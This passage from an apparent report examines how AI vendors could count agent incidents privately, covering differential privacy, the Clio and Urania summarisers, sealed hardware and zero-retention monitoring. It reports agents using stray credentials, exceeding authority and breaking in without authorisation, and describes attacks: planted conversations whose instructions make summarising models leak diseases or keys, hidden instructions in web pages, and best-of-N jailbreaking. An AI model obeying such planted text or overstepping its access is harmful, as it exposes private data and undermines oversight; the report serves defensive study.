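Organizations have deployed this technology without waiting for the standard. The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) began using Prio in 2020 to measure how well COVID-19 exposure apps worked, and later reported that it had processed more than 12 billion measurements. *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) reports that ISRG's current service, Divvi Up, which uses the IETF protocol, has handled over 4.5 billion reports in more than three years, with peaks above 450 million a week. Splitting a report takes a device less than a millisecond.

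Firefox uses the service to count things that Mozilla doesn't want to know about individuals, such as how many people visit a page with a known fault. Mozilla's *Data Collection* lists the protocol, with added noise, among the few approved ways to handle browsing data. Most of Firefox's telemetry is less sensitive and still carries an identifier for each installation. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP) Extensions for the Attribution API* (2026), by Mozilla's Martin Thomson, proposes extending the protocol to support differentially private totals.

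None of these deployments counts agents' incidents, but a vendor could use the same software to count them. Jones and Geoghegan say the hardest part has been finding an independent organisation to run the second server, which is the problem Divvi Up exists to solve. For agents, an industry body might run it. The operators of the two servers would also have to decide in advance what to count, because they couldn't go back to the original reports to count something else.

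### Common faults and single catastrophes

These methods work well for common events. If 1% of a million agents used a credential from outside their task, the true count would be 10,000. Even if each device added noise at ε = 1, the vendor's estimate would usually be within about 1,900 of the true count. Central noise or secure aggregation would make the error negligible if the unit of protection were one agent.

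Trends are also measurable, though protecting whole firms makes them harder to see. In the earlier example, a new version halves the incident rate, from 100 incidents in 10 million sessions to 50. The difference of 50 has a standard error of about 12 from chance alone. If the vendor protects each firm's record in each total at ε = 1, with a cap of five reports per firm, the added noise raises the standard error to about 16. The improvement would still be visible, as long as few firms exceeded the cap.

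Counting many kinds of fault at once is harder. Erlingsson and colleagues give a rule of thumb for on-device noise at ε = ln 3: a collector can detect at most about √N / 10 different values from N reports. A vendor with one report from each of 10,000 firms could therefore detect about ten fault fingerprints, and only if they were all roughly equally common.

Differential privacy can hide a single catastrophe. Suppose a regulator watches a weekly total, published with ε = 1 for each firm, for the first case of an agent shutting down a hospital's systems. The regulator accepts a false alarm in 5% of the weeks with no such case. By the definition of differential privacy, an alarm can be at most 2.7 times as likely in a week with one case as in a week with none, so the regulator would catch the event at most 13.6% of the time. No other way of adding noise could raise this limit at the same ε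 and false-alarm rate, because a total that reliably revealed the event would also reveal a large change in one firm's record.

Secure aggregation without noise would give the regulator an exact count of one. The regulator would then know that an agent had shut down a hospital's systems somewhere, but it could not find out which agent did it or why unless the hospital or the vendor came forward.

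## Can a language model summarise private agent records without leaking them?

Secure aggregation and differential privacy work on counts of events chosen in advance, so a vendor that hadn't thought of agents using stray passwords would have no category for the bank's incident. Finding faults that nobody has listed requires reading the records, and a language model can read far more of them than people can. It can then describe what many records have in common without showing any of them to an analyst, but the descriptions could include private details.

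### How Clio works

Anthropic introduced the best-known system of this kind, Clio, in December 2024, and later used it for the study of a million tool calls. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a series of steps that turn raw conversations into short descriptions of groups:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details. Ordinary software works out simpler features, such as the number of turns.
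2. Clio converts each answer into an embedding and groups similar ones with an algorithm called k-means. The algorithm places a chosen number of centre points among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, and adjusts the centres until the groups settle.
3. Clio discards any group, or cluster, with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 answers from each cluster and 50 similar answers from outside it. It writes a title and a two-sentence description of what sets the cluster apart, again with instructions to omit private details.
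5. Another model call rates each description for privacy, from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes descriptions rated 1 or 2.

Clio arranges the clusters from broad topics to narrow ones, and analysts see each cluster's title, description and size. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49.

For coding agents, the question in step 1 could be "What did the agent do that the user had not asked for?" If enough agents had used passwords they came across, a cluster might appear with a title such as "Log in with credentials found in old files", even though nobody had thought to look for that behaviour.

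### How well it worked in tests

To test accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, whereas guessing would have got 5%. On a second set about harmful subjects, it got 84% right, partly because some of the topics overlapped. In both tests, Clio formed its own small clusters but sorted them into topics it had been given. The percentages therefore show how well it sorts conversations, but are weaker evidence of whether it would discover an unknown problem. When Clio also had to create the broad topics, Tamkin and colleagues judged the results sensible but gave no score.

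They also tested privacy on 5,000 real conversations. The automated auditor rated about 10% of the raw conversations 1 or 2. That share fell to about 1.5% after step 1, and no cluster description scored below 4.

That last result covers far fewer than 5,000 descriptions, because each one summarises many conversations. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret so that people running abusive campaigns can't work out how large a campaign could grow unnoticed. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in the cost estimate, there would have been about 50 descriptions. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is compatible with a leak rate of up to 6%.

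The result also depends on the auditor. It correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, but Anthropic had made the unsafe descriptions by inserting fictional private details into safe ones. An auditor that spots an inserted name might still miss a combination of ordinary facts that identifies someone.

### What it has found

Anthropic has used Clio to uncover abuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request looked harmless, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, then ran Clio to look for harms the company hadn't predicted.

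Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety filters. The filters wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A vendor could similarly check a rule for detecting misused credentials by looking for clusters of suspicious logins that the rule rarely flagged.

For safety work, however, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the automated privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. The evidence that Clio finds abuse therefore comes from a version without two of its four privacy layers. With all four in place, analysts would miss most rare faults. If one session in 100,000 had a particular fault, a sample of 250,000 would contain two or three cases. With a minimum cluster size of 50, the fault could form a cluster only if Clio processed about 5 million sessions and grouped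 all the cases together.

### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. METR studied conversations from Claude Code, and its early results concern how much time the agent saves. The sample included only individual users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, so it would not have included the bank's sessions.

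Researchers who can't read the conversations have trouble noticing when a badly worded question produces misleading clusters. The three groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude users' conversations.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will find something wrong in every conversation if asked what went wrong in each one. Cluster titles also tend to be exaggerated, so a correct answer without caveats might be labelled "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to learn what each category contains. A vendor could similarly use clusters to discover a fault, then add it to the fixed list of events that agents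 report.

Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from them. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic considers a private company's internal tool very unlikely to be identified this way, partly because the studies excluded business customers, a protection that safety telemetry from deployers wouldn't have.

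### An attack with planted conversations

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that its privacy layers could fail together. They considered a formal guarantee such as differential privacy hard to apply to free text. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker could make all the layers fail at once.

Researchers attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using 100 artificial medical conversations as targets. They mixed each target with real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wanted to learn a disease mentioned in the conversation. When the minimum cluster size was 50, the attacker planted 49 conversations that resembled the target, so that together they would form a cluster just large enough to keep. The planted text also contained instructions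 that led the models to include the target's medical history in the cluster's description.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Chats in the sample | Symptoms known | Targets for which the attacker could name a disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 65 of 100 |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17 of 100 |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26 of 100 |
| Claude | 10,000 | 5 | 8 of 100 |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2 of 100 |

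The 65% figure that Annamalai and colleagues emphasise is for Qwen models, and Anthropic hadn't designed Clio's instructions for those models. The attack worked less often with Claude models, but it was still dangerous because the attacker could tell when it had worked. In the tests with one known symptom, every disease the attacker named from Claude's summaries was correct, as were all but one of those named from Qwen's.

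Across four families of models, 163 descriptions revealed the disease, and the automated auditor flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy rating, often on the grounds that an age, a gender and a disease are general information.

A further test, closer to the bank's problem, targeted 100 requests to build an app, each containing a company's name and a secret access key. The attacker knew the company's name and the type of app, and extracted the key in 56 cases. This was easier because the requests asked for the key to appear exactly as written. In the other 44 cases, the first summary left out the key.

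Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It announces the period a study covers only afterwards, samples conversations at random, and has staff review every description before release. If it drew 250,000 conversations from 100 million, an attacker would have to plant about 20,000 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would still be left out 399 times in 400.

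Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and that the Imperial College audit didn't test this kind of attack. They also developed a version of the attack that makes the leaked description look harmless to a human reviewer. Kairouz helped develop a rival system at Google, but Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the team reported it.

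The random sample seems to be Anthropic's best defence, and it works because Claude has so many users. An industry body that summarised a few thousand incident records would have much less protection, especially if it read all of them.

### Adding differential privacy to summaries

The rival system, *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), keeps Clio's general design but adds noise wherever private conversations affect the output. It chooses cluster centres with a differentially private method, then adds noise to each cluster's size and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. It then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the top keywords to the model that writes the cluster's description.

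The writing model never receives a conversation. If someone at the bank had pasted in a password, the model couldn't repeat it, whatever instructions an attacker had planted, because the password wouldn't be on the list. Urania can build the list from the private conversations, but it includes a word only if enough conversations share it. The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on any model following its instructions.

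Urania's summaries lose a lot of detail when noise is added for privacy. Liu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of topics in ordinary summaries that also appeared in Urania's. Coverage was 91% without noise, 72% at a total privacy budget of ε = 17 (with about 3,700 clusters), and 8% at ε = 5 (with about 300 clusters). Even at ε = 5, the stricter setting, including one conversation could make a result up to about 150 times as likely. At ε = 17, the limit is about 24 million times.

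Language model judges still preferred Urania's summaries 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, since both kinds of summary averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, and Urania placed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Urania could easily put a cluster of agents misusing passwords under "Software Development and Databases".

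Noise made the planted-conversation attack less reliable. At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the diseases the attacker named were correct, depending on the models. At ε = 50, the attacker was right every time against Qwen. Annamalai and colleagues chose these large privacy budgets for comparison with Clio's auditor and don't recommend them for real use.

Urania's guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, and the bank might contribute thousands. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) proposes combining each user's conversations and limiting their total influence before adding noise. Treating the bank as one user would protect all its conversations together, but would lose as much accuracy as when a central party protects a firm's entire incident count.

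Google has since used Urania on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) applies it to requests to Nano Banana, Google's image generator, to learn what people ask for without anyone viewing their images or conversations. Urania is better suited to finding broad trends like these than unusual faults.

### Reading records inside sealed hardware

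Urania limits what people can learn from the published summaries, but whoever runs it still holds the original conversations. A bank that won't give its traces to a vendor also needs protection from the vendor. Google's "provably private insights" addresses this by running the model that reads the records inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. Google also uses such environments to count words typed on phones.

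The processor encrypts the sealed program's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. But the bank can't see the vendor's computer, so it needs evidence that the right program is running there. Remote attestation provides this evidence in the form of a statement signed by the hardware. Drawing on the procedure in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), a system for private analytics, the bank and vendor could proceed as follows:

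1. The vendor publishes the program's code for inspection, together with a hash of the finished program.
2. The vendor's processor loads the program into sealed memory, computes its hash and signs a statement containing it.
3. The bank's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one.
4. If they match, the software encrypts the trace so that only the sealed program can read it.

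The signature is trustworthy because the chip's maker vouches for the signing key. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) explains that AMD's processors sign with keys unique to each chip, and that a chain of certificates links these keys to AMD. Attestation shows only which program is running, so someone still has to read the code to check that it doesn't, for example, save a copy of every trace.

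Lagzdin and Ramage describe how Google summarises private transcripts from its Recorder app. A phone encrypts a transcript and specifies which processing steps may use it. A separate sealed program holds the decryption keys and releases them only to those steps. Inside sealed hardware, a small model, Gemma 3 4B, assigns each transcript to a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting. Another program counts the transcripts in each category, adds noise to the counts, and releases only the noisy totals.

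Google can change the question it asks the model without weakening the guarantee, because the noise limits each person's effect on the totals whatever the model answers. Even a question designed to single out one user would reveal very little about them. A vendor could therefore ask about stray passwords one month and deleted backups the next, without installing new counting rules on every customer's machines. But it would receive totals for short labels instead of Clio's descriptions, so it would learn that a fault was common but not much about how it happened.

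Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that the system is already in production. In October 2025, Google was still planning to run the analysis on its faster AI chips, which would make detailed reading of transcripts practical. A related Google product, Private AI Compute, suggests that this is feasible. According to The Hacker News (2025), it runs Google's most capable models on such chips within a sealed system, but to answer users' requests rather than to analyse them.

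### Breaking the seal

Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments. The TEE.fail attack, disclosed in October 2025, uses a cheap device placed between a memory chip and the motherboard to record the encrypted data passing through. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, and that the attack takes about three minutes. It works against current protections from Intel and AMD. According to SecurityWeek, it can also undermine Nvidia's by stealing the keys that sign attestation statements.

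An attacker with those keys can run a program in ordinary, readable memory and still produce a valid statement that the program is sealed. The bank's checks would pass, and the bank would send its traces to a machine whose operator could read them.

An outsider would struggle to get a device into a guarded data centre. But the bank wants protection from the vendor, and the vendor or its cloud provider has physical access and controls the operating system. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem, according to SC Media.

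Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan server processors. Google's Recorder system uses the same AMD technology, though Lagzdin and Ramage don't specify the chip generation.

Sealed hardware is still better than a vendor's promise not to look, because a dishonest operator would have to carry out a deliberate attack instead of just opening a file. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* combines sealed hardware with cryptography, so that privacy depends less on any one safeguard. Cryptographic aggregation can protect answers while they are being added up, but a model still has to read the original text somewhere.

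The bank could instead run an agreed model on its own machines and send only the resulting category through secure aggregation. The vendor would then have to trust the bank to run the model honestly. Attestation could help here too, since the bank's hardware could prove to the vendor which model produced the category.

### From chats to agent traces

A trace is usually much longer than a chat. Clio's cost estimate was based on an average of 1,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process) per conversation. At the same prices, processing 100,000 traces of 100,000 tokens each would cost about $2,500, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

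An accurate summary can still omit the important step. In a manual review of 200 conversations, Anthropic found that 96% of the summaries were accurate, and that the main failures came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the topics. A summary of the bank's session might accurately report that the user asked for a repaired test but omit the login. Clio also puts each conversation in only one cluster, so a session with two unrelated faults would count towards only one of them.

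More specific questions would help, such as whether the agent used any access the user hadn't given it. But the more specific the question, the more the analyst has to know about the fault beforehand. A vendor could ask about several broad kinds of misbehaviour, allowing "nothing notable" as an answer. Anthropic's published accuracy figures wouldn't apply to these questions, because Anthropic measured accuracy on conversation topics, not on judgements about how a model behaved.

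Attackers can also reach the summarising model through an agent's trace, without opening accounts and planting conversations as the attack on Clio required. The trace includes web pages, emails and files that the agent reads, which outsiders may have written. Someone could hide instructions for the summarising model in a public web page and wait for agents to visit it. If the model could answer only from a fixed list, the worst result would be a wrong count, but if it writes a free-text summary, the instructions might make it reveal secrets from elsewhere in the trace.

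Minimum cluster sizes, like the threshold for fingerprints, would have to be measured in companies instead of accounts, since fifty accounts using a coding agent might all belong to developers at the bank. A fault would then have to spread much further before anyone saw it.

Vendors also need realistic traces to test these systems on. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) presents a collection of traces for studying failures in groups of agents. To protect privacy, the traces were taken from public tasks, stripped of file paths and personal identifiers, and each inspected by hand before release. A vendor could insert known faults into traces like these and count how many the summaries mention. The result would probably be too optimistic, since agents working on public tasks would encounter fewer passwords that someone forgot to remove than agents working in a bank's old code.

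## How do AI vendors monitor customers whose data they do not keep?

Many organisations with sensitive traces, such as banks and hospitals, use zero data retention. The vendor can still run automated checks on each request as it arrives, but keeps no earlier requests to compare it with. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system that looks for patterns across many requests while the customer stores the records.

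### What zero data retention covers

Companies usually connect their agents to a model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers need OpenAI's approval to have their content left out of these logs. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises approved customers that it won't keep their content, let its staff read it, or train on it unless they opt in.

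The promise of zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI must report apparent child sexual abuse material under US law, so it keeps images that its software flags and has staff review them. Some features also need storage, such as Anthropic's Files API, which keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them, whatever the customer's agreement. When an agent calls an outside tool, the tool's operator applies its own retention policy. An agent at a bank with a zero data retention agreement could therefore still leave records with several companies.

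### Why vendors want to compare requests

An attacker can divide a harmful task into requests that look harmless. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another, and the questions together suggest a cyberattack.

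Repetition can also reveal an attack. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt that the model should refuse, hoping that one gets through. If each variation had a 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 300 independent attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. If a vendor discards each request after checking it, the vendor can't tell that the same customer has sent many similar ones.

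Agents complicate this because a single request can contain much of the session so far. A check on the last request from the bank's agent could in principle find the login to the live database. But that check couldn't show that agents had done the same in 20 other sessions that week. A thief using a developer's account would also be hard to recognise from one request, because that requires knowing how the developer normally behaves.

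### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring customers of two new models to let it keep their prompts and responses for 30 days. The models were Claude Fable 5, which was generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which was available only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that customers with zero data retention had to turn retention on to use either model, including through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They could keep zero data retention when using older models.

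Under the rule, Anthropic's software scans the records, and staff can normally read a conversation only if the software flags it. A small group of approved reviewers reads the flagged conversations, and a log they can't alter shows each time they open one. Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless its software has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article published that August, the company can keep flagged content for up to two years.

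Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to the same article. So did the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of AI reasoning and didn't want to expose its private questions. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because of privacy rules. Anthropic also heard the more practical objection that companies may have to notify all their customers and update their contracts when they add a vendor to the list of those storing their data.

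In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt similar rules. But it called the rule essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's account of the implementation guide, explains how the system selects and stores records. Combined with OpenAI's own description, it suggests that the bank's records would go through these steps:

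1. The bank's agent sends a request. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, checks the exchange.
2. If the classifier refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response.
3. The system writes the encrypted record to the bank's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where it expires after 30 days. The bank must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy.
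4. OpenAI's software reads related records together and looks for signs of misuse, or of an agent exceeding its authority.
5. If the software finds a risk, the bank receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.
6. The bank investigates using its own records. It can share some of them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

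The bank can also add its own encryption key, so that OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record. To look for patterns, OpenAI's software must still be able to read the record with the bank's permission.

The selection in step 2 may limit what the system can find. Suppose two requests look harmless separately but suspicious together, and the classifier refers neither. If the sampling rule picked 1% of requests independently, it would pick both in only 1 of 10,000 such cases. OpenAI could make this less likely to go unnoticed by having the classifier refer borderline requests, or by sampling whole accounts instead of single requests. Best-of-N jailbreaking would be easier to catch. A 1% sample of 300 attempts would contain three on average, and the classifier would probably refer many of the others.

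OpenAI also offers Private Retention, a version that stores the encrypted records on OpenAI's own infrastructure. In August, OpenAI promised that customers would control the keys for such storage and that its staff would have no copy. Its later developer documentation rules out human review "unless required by applicable law". OpenAI can move a customer to this version for particular models by giving written notice.

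A third arrangement, Safety Retention, lets OpenAI's staff read content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI can impose this on a customer, again with written notice, when it considers doing so reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A bank that signs up for zero data retention therefore can't assume it will keep those terms for every future model.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

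On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The Stack reported that customers would still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, but in their own cloud accounts, although some news coverage described the change as dropping the retention requirement.

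Anthropic describes its software as analysing "a rolling window of traffic". This suggests that it stores all of a customer's monitored traffic, whereas OpenAI's stores only what a classifier or sampling rule selects. Storing everything would make it easier to connect requests that look harmless separately, but the bank would have many more sensitive records to protect.

The records can stay in the bank's storage at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under the bank's encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. It sends alerts directly to the bank. Anthropic's announcement does not mention Anthropic receiving a category and severity, as OpenAI does.

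Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so enabling the first doesn't necessarily enable the other two. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the bank's cloud provider charges for storing, reading, writing and transferring the records.

### How far the rollouts have got

OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing in phases on 22 September. It had promised a technical white paper that month, and the paper was out by late November, when OpenAI's developer documentation was referring customers to an appendix of it. The system is now one of the settings that approved customers can use, though OpenAI hasn't said how many use it.

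Anthropic is further behind. It had aimed to make its system broadly available in the autumn, but on 24 November its *Covered Models* still described the phased rollout in the future tense. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the form for requesting access, describes the rollout as under way, so some customers may already have the system. The 30-day rule remains the default for versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos.

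While they wait, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ordinary zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic still checks their requests with real-time classifiers, but it has no stored records to search for longer patterns. For now, it has accepted the monitoring gap it cited in August as a reason for the 30-day rule. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

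### Does software count as a reader?

The main criticism of both systems is that the vendor's software still has to decrypt and read what customers send. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you". A bank that trusts Anthropic's staff but not its software would gain little from automated monitoring.

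The companies say the customer controls where the records are and who can open them. One bank quoted in Anthropic's announcement approved of this division of roles: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Other customers, including Stripe and Snowflake, welcomed the design. These statements show that some companies with strict privacy requirements find it acceptable, but Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and most were describing a product they hadn't yet used.

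Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks the approach is feasible but hard to verify. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Gogia points out that security teams have worked for a generation with indicators derived from data rather than the data itself. Any system that detects behaviour over time has to store some information about it. It is hard for the bank to confirm that the software stores and sends only what the vendor has promised.

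Remote attestation from sealed hardware could provide some of this evidence by showing the bank which program was reading its records. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, recommends such methods for safety monitoring but lists software updates among the unsolved problems. Each update changes the program, so someone has to inspect the new version before the bank can rely on an attestation again. This inspection could delay a vendor that wants to update its detector within hours of finding a new kind of attack.

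Independent auditors could inspect the software on behalf of all customers, but neither company had published an audit when it announced its system. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* also pointed out that the technical details weren't public. OpenAI's white paper provides some of those details, but it isn't independent evidence that the software follows the design it describes.

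### Who decides what is suspicious?

Customers also don't know what will trigger an alert. Both companies name broad categories, such as cyberattacks, but had not disclosed their specific criteria when they announced the systems. They have reason to keep some details secret, because an attacker who knew the software looked for 50 similar requests could stop at 49. But without the criteria, a bank can't predict whether its own security tests will trigger an alert.

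False alarms could be common, since most of the alerts that Uber's analysts reviewed were either false or not malicious. If OpenAI received an alert labelled as a severe cyberattack, it couldn't tell from the label whether the bank was testing its own systems. The bank could explain, but it might have to share some of its private records to prove its case, and it could lose access to the model if it didn't.

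Sending the alert to the customer works best when the customer is the victim. A bank whose employee is misusing the model, or whose credentials someone has stolen, wants to find the culprit. It can also match the alert to personnel files and network logs that the vendor never sees. But if a criminal group set up a company to get access to the model, an alert would warn the group that it had been detected. OpenAI can still act on the category and severity, and both companies check which organisations are eligible.

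### The customer's new work

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that regulated companies, such as banks, must have their own staff read the alerts because nobody at Anthropic does. Gogia makes a similar point about OpenAI's system, arguing that zero data retention shifts the burden of investigation but does not remove it.

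Anthropic presents this as something customers asked for. Many regulated companies can't let outsiders read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety, and already have staff cleared to see it. Large banks have teams that watch for misuse by employees, so they could probably handle the alerts, but a small company might have nobody with the time or skill to investigate how an agent behaved over several sessions.

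The bank would also have up to 30 days of stored exchanges that it might not otherwise have kept. Its security and retention policies would have to cover them, and its opponents in a lawsuit might ask for them. In the *New York Times'* copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because it had never kept their data. Neither company had said by late August whether a court could demand logs on a customer's servers as part of a lawsuit against the vendor.

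### Turning alerts into totals

Both systems produce alerts about individual customers. An alert can prompt the bank to investigate one of its agents, but a regulator can't use it to learn how often agents across the industry misuse passwords. Neither company has announced plans to publish totals from its system, and neither appears to have published any as of early December.

Vendors do release some figures, but these don't show how often agents go wrong. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* describes a report in which OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users. That number gives some indication of OpenAI's enforcement, but it has no denominator and mostly concerns people misusing models, not agents going wrong. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company gave API customers a dashboard of blocked requests, grouped by a code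 for each end user. Each customer can therefore count some of its own safety events but can't compare its count with other customers' counts.

OpenAI could calculate a basic alert rate without seeing any more content. It already receives each alert's category and severity, and it keeps usage statistics for managing its service. From these it could calculate, for example, the number of severe cyber alerts per million requests. An incident rate would require more information, much of which only customers have.

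| What an incident rate needs | OpenAI's system | Anthropic's system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | OpenAI has the category and severity of each | Customers have the alerts |
| Amount of use | OpenAI has usage statistics | Anthropic or the cloud provider probably has usage statistics |
| Whether each alert was correct | The customer knows, if it investigates | The customer knows, if it investigates |
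| Incidents that raised no alert | The random sample could help estimate these | Someone would have to check a sample of the stored traffic |

The customer could supply the missing information about alerts by sending back one of a few fixed answers after each investigation, such as "real incident", "authorised test" or "false alarm". This would reveal no prompts or code. But customers would have to apply the same definitions, and a company that feared punishment might choose "false alarm" too often.

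OpenAI's sampling rule could be particularly useful for estimating what its classifier misses. Suppose customers run 10 million sessions, and investigators confirm 60 incidents among those that the classifier referred. They also check a random 1% of the other sessions and find two more incidents. Each of those two represents about 100 sessions like it, so the estimated total is:

60 + 2 / 0.01 = 260

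A count based only on the classifier's referrals would have missed most of the incidents. The estimate is still rough, because finding two cases in the sample is consistent with a total of about 85 to 780. The sample would also contain about 100,000 sessions, so software would have to do most of the checking and would miss some incidents.

The categories would need to change as well. Both companies designed their systems mainly to catch misuse by people, although OpenAI also mentions agents that continue after someone tells them to stop. The bank's agent might trigger an alert for stolen credentials even though the developer meant no harm. A count that combined such alerts with real theft would be of little use to someone trying to fix the model. A separate category for agents that exceed their authority would help, provided both vendors defined it the same way.

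The 30-day limit would make it hard to count newly discovered faults. When Anthropic searched its own test records in July for unauthorised break-ins, it found one from April. Under either system, a customer's records from April would probably have expired by then, so a vendor could count cases of a new fault only as far back as about a month before it knew what to look for.

Customers using Anthropic's system would have to send in counts of their alerts, because Anthropic may not have them. Secure aggregation could add up the counts without revealing any company's number. If each company's count were capped at five incidents, the noise needed to protect its whole record at ε = 1 would hardly affect a total of 500 incidents, but it would make the count for a category with only three incidents useless.

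## What made aviation's safety reporting work, and does it carry over?

US aviation has collected sensitive safety data from pilots and competing airlines for about 50 years, and people who want AI companies to share incidents often cite it as a model. The data comes through three channels. Pilots and other workers send written reports to NASA. Airlines analyse recordings of their own flights. A programme called ASIAS pools data from many airlines. NASA's channel is the best known, but flight recordings are closer to safety telemetry because they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

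### Written reports to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that this airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

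The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to an agency that couldn't punish them, so NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, with funding from the FAA.

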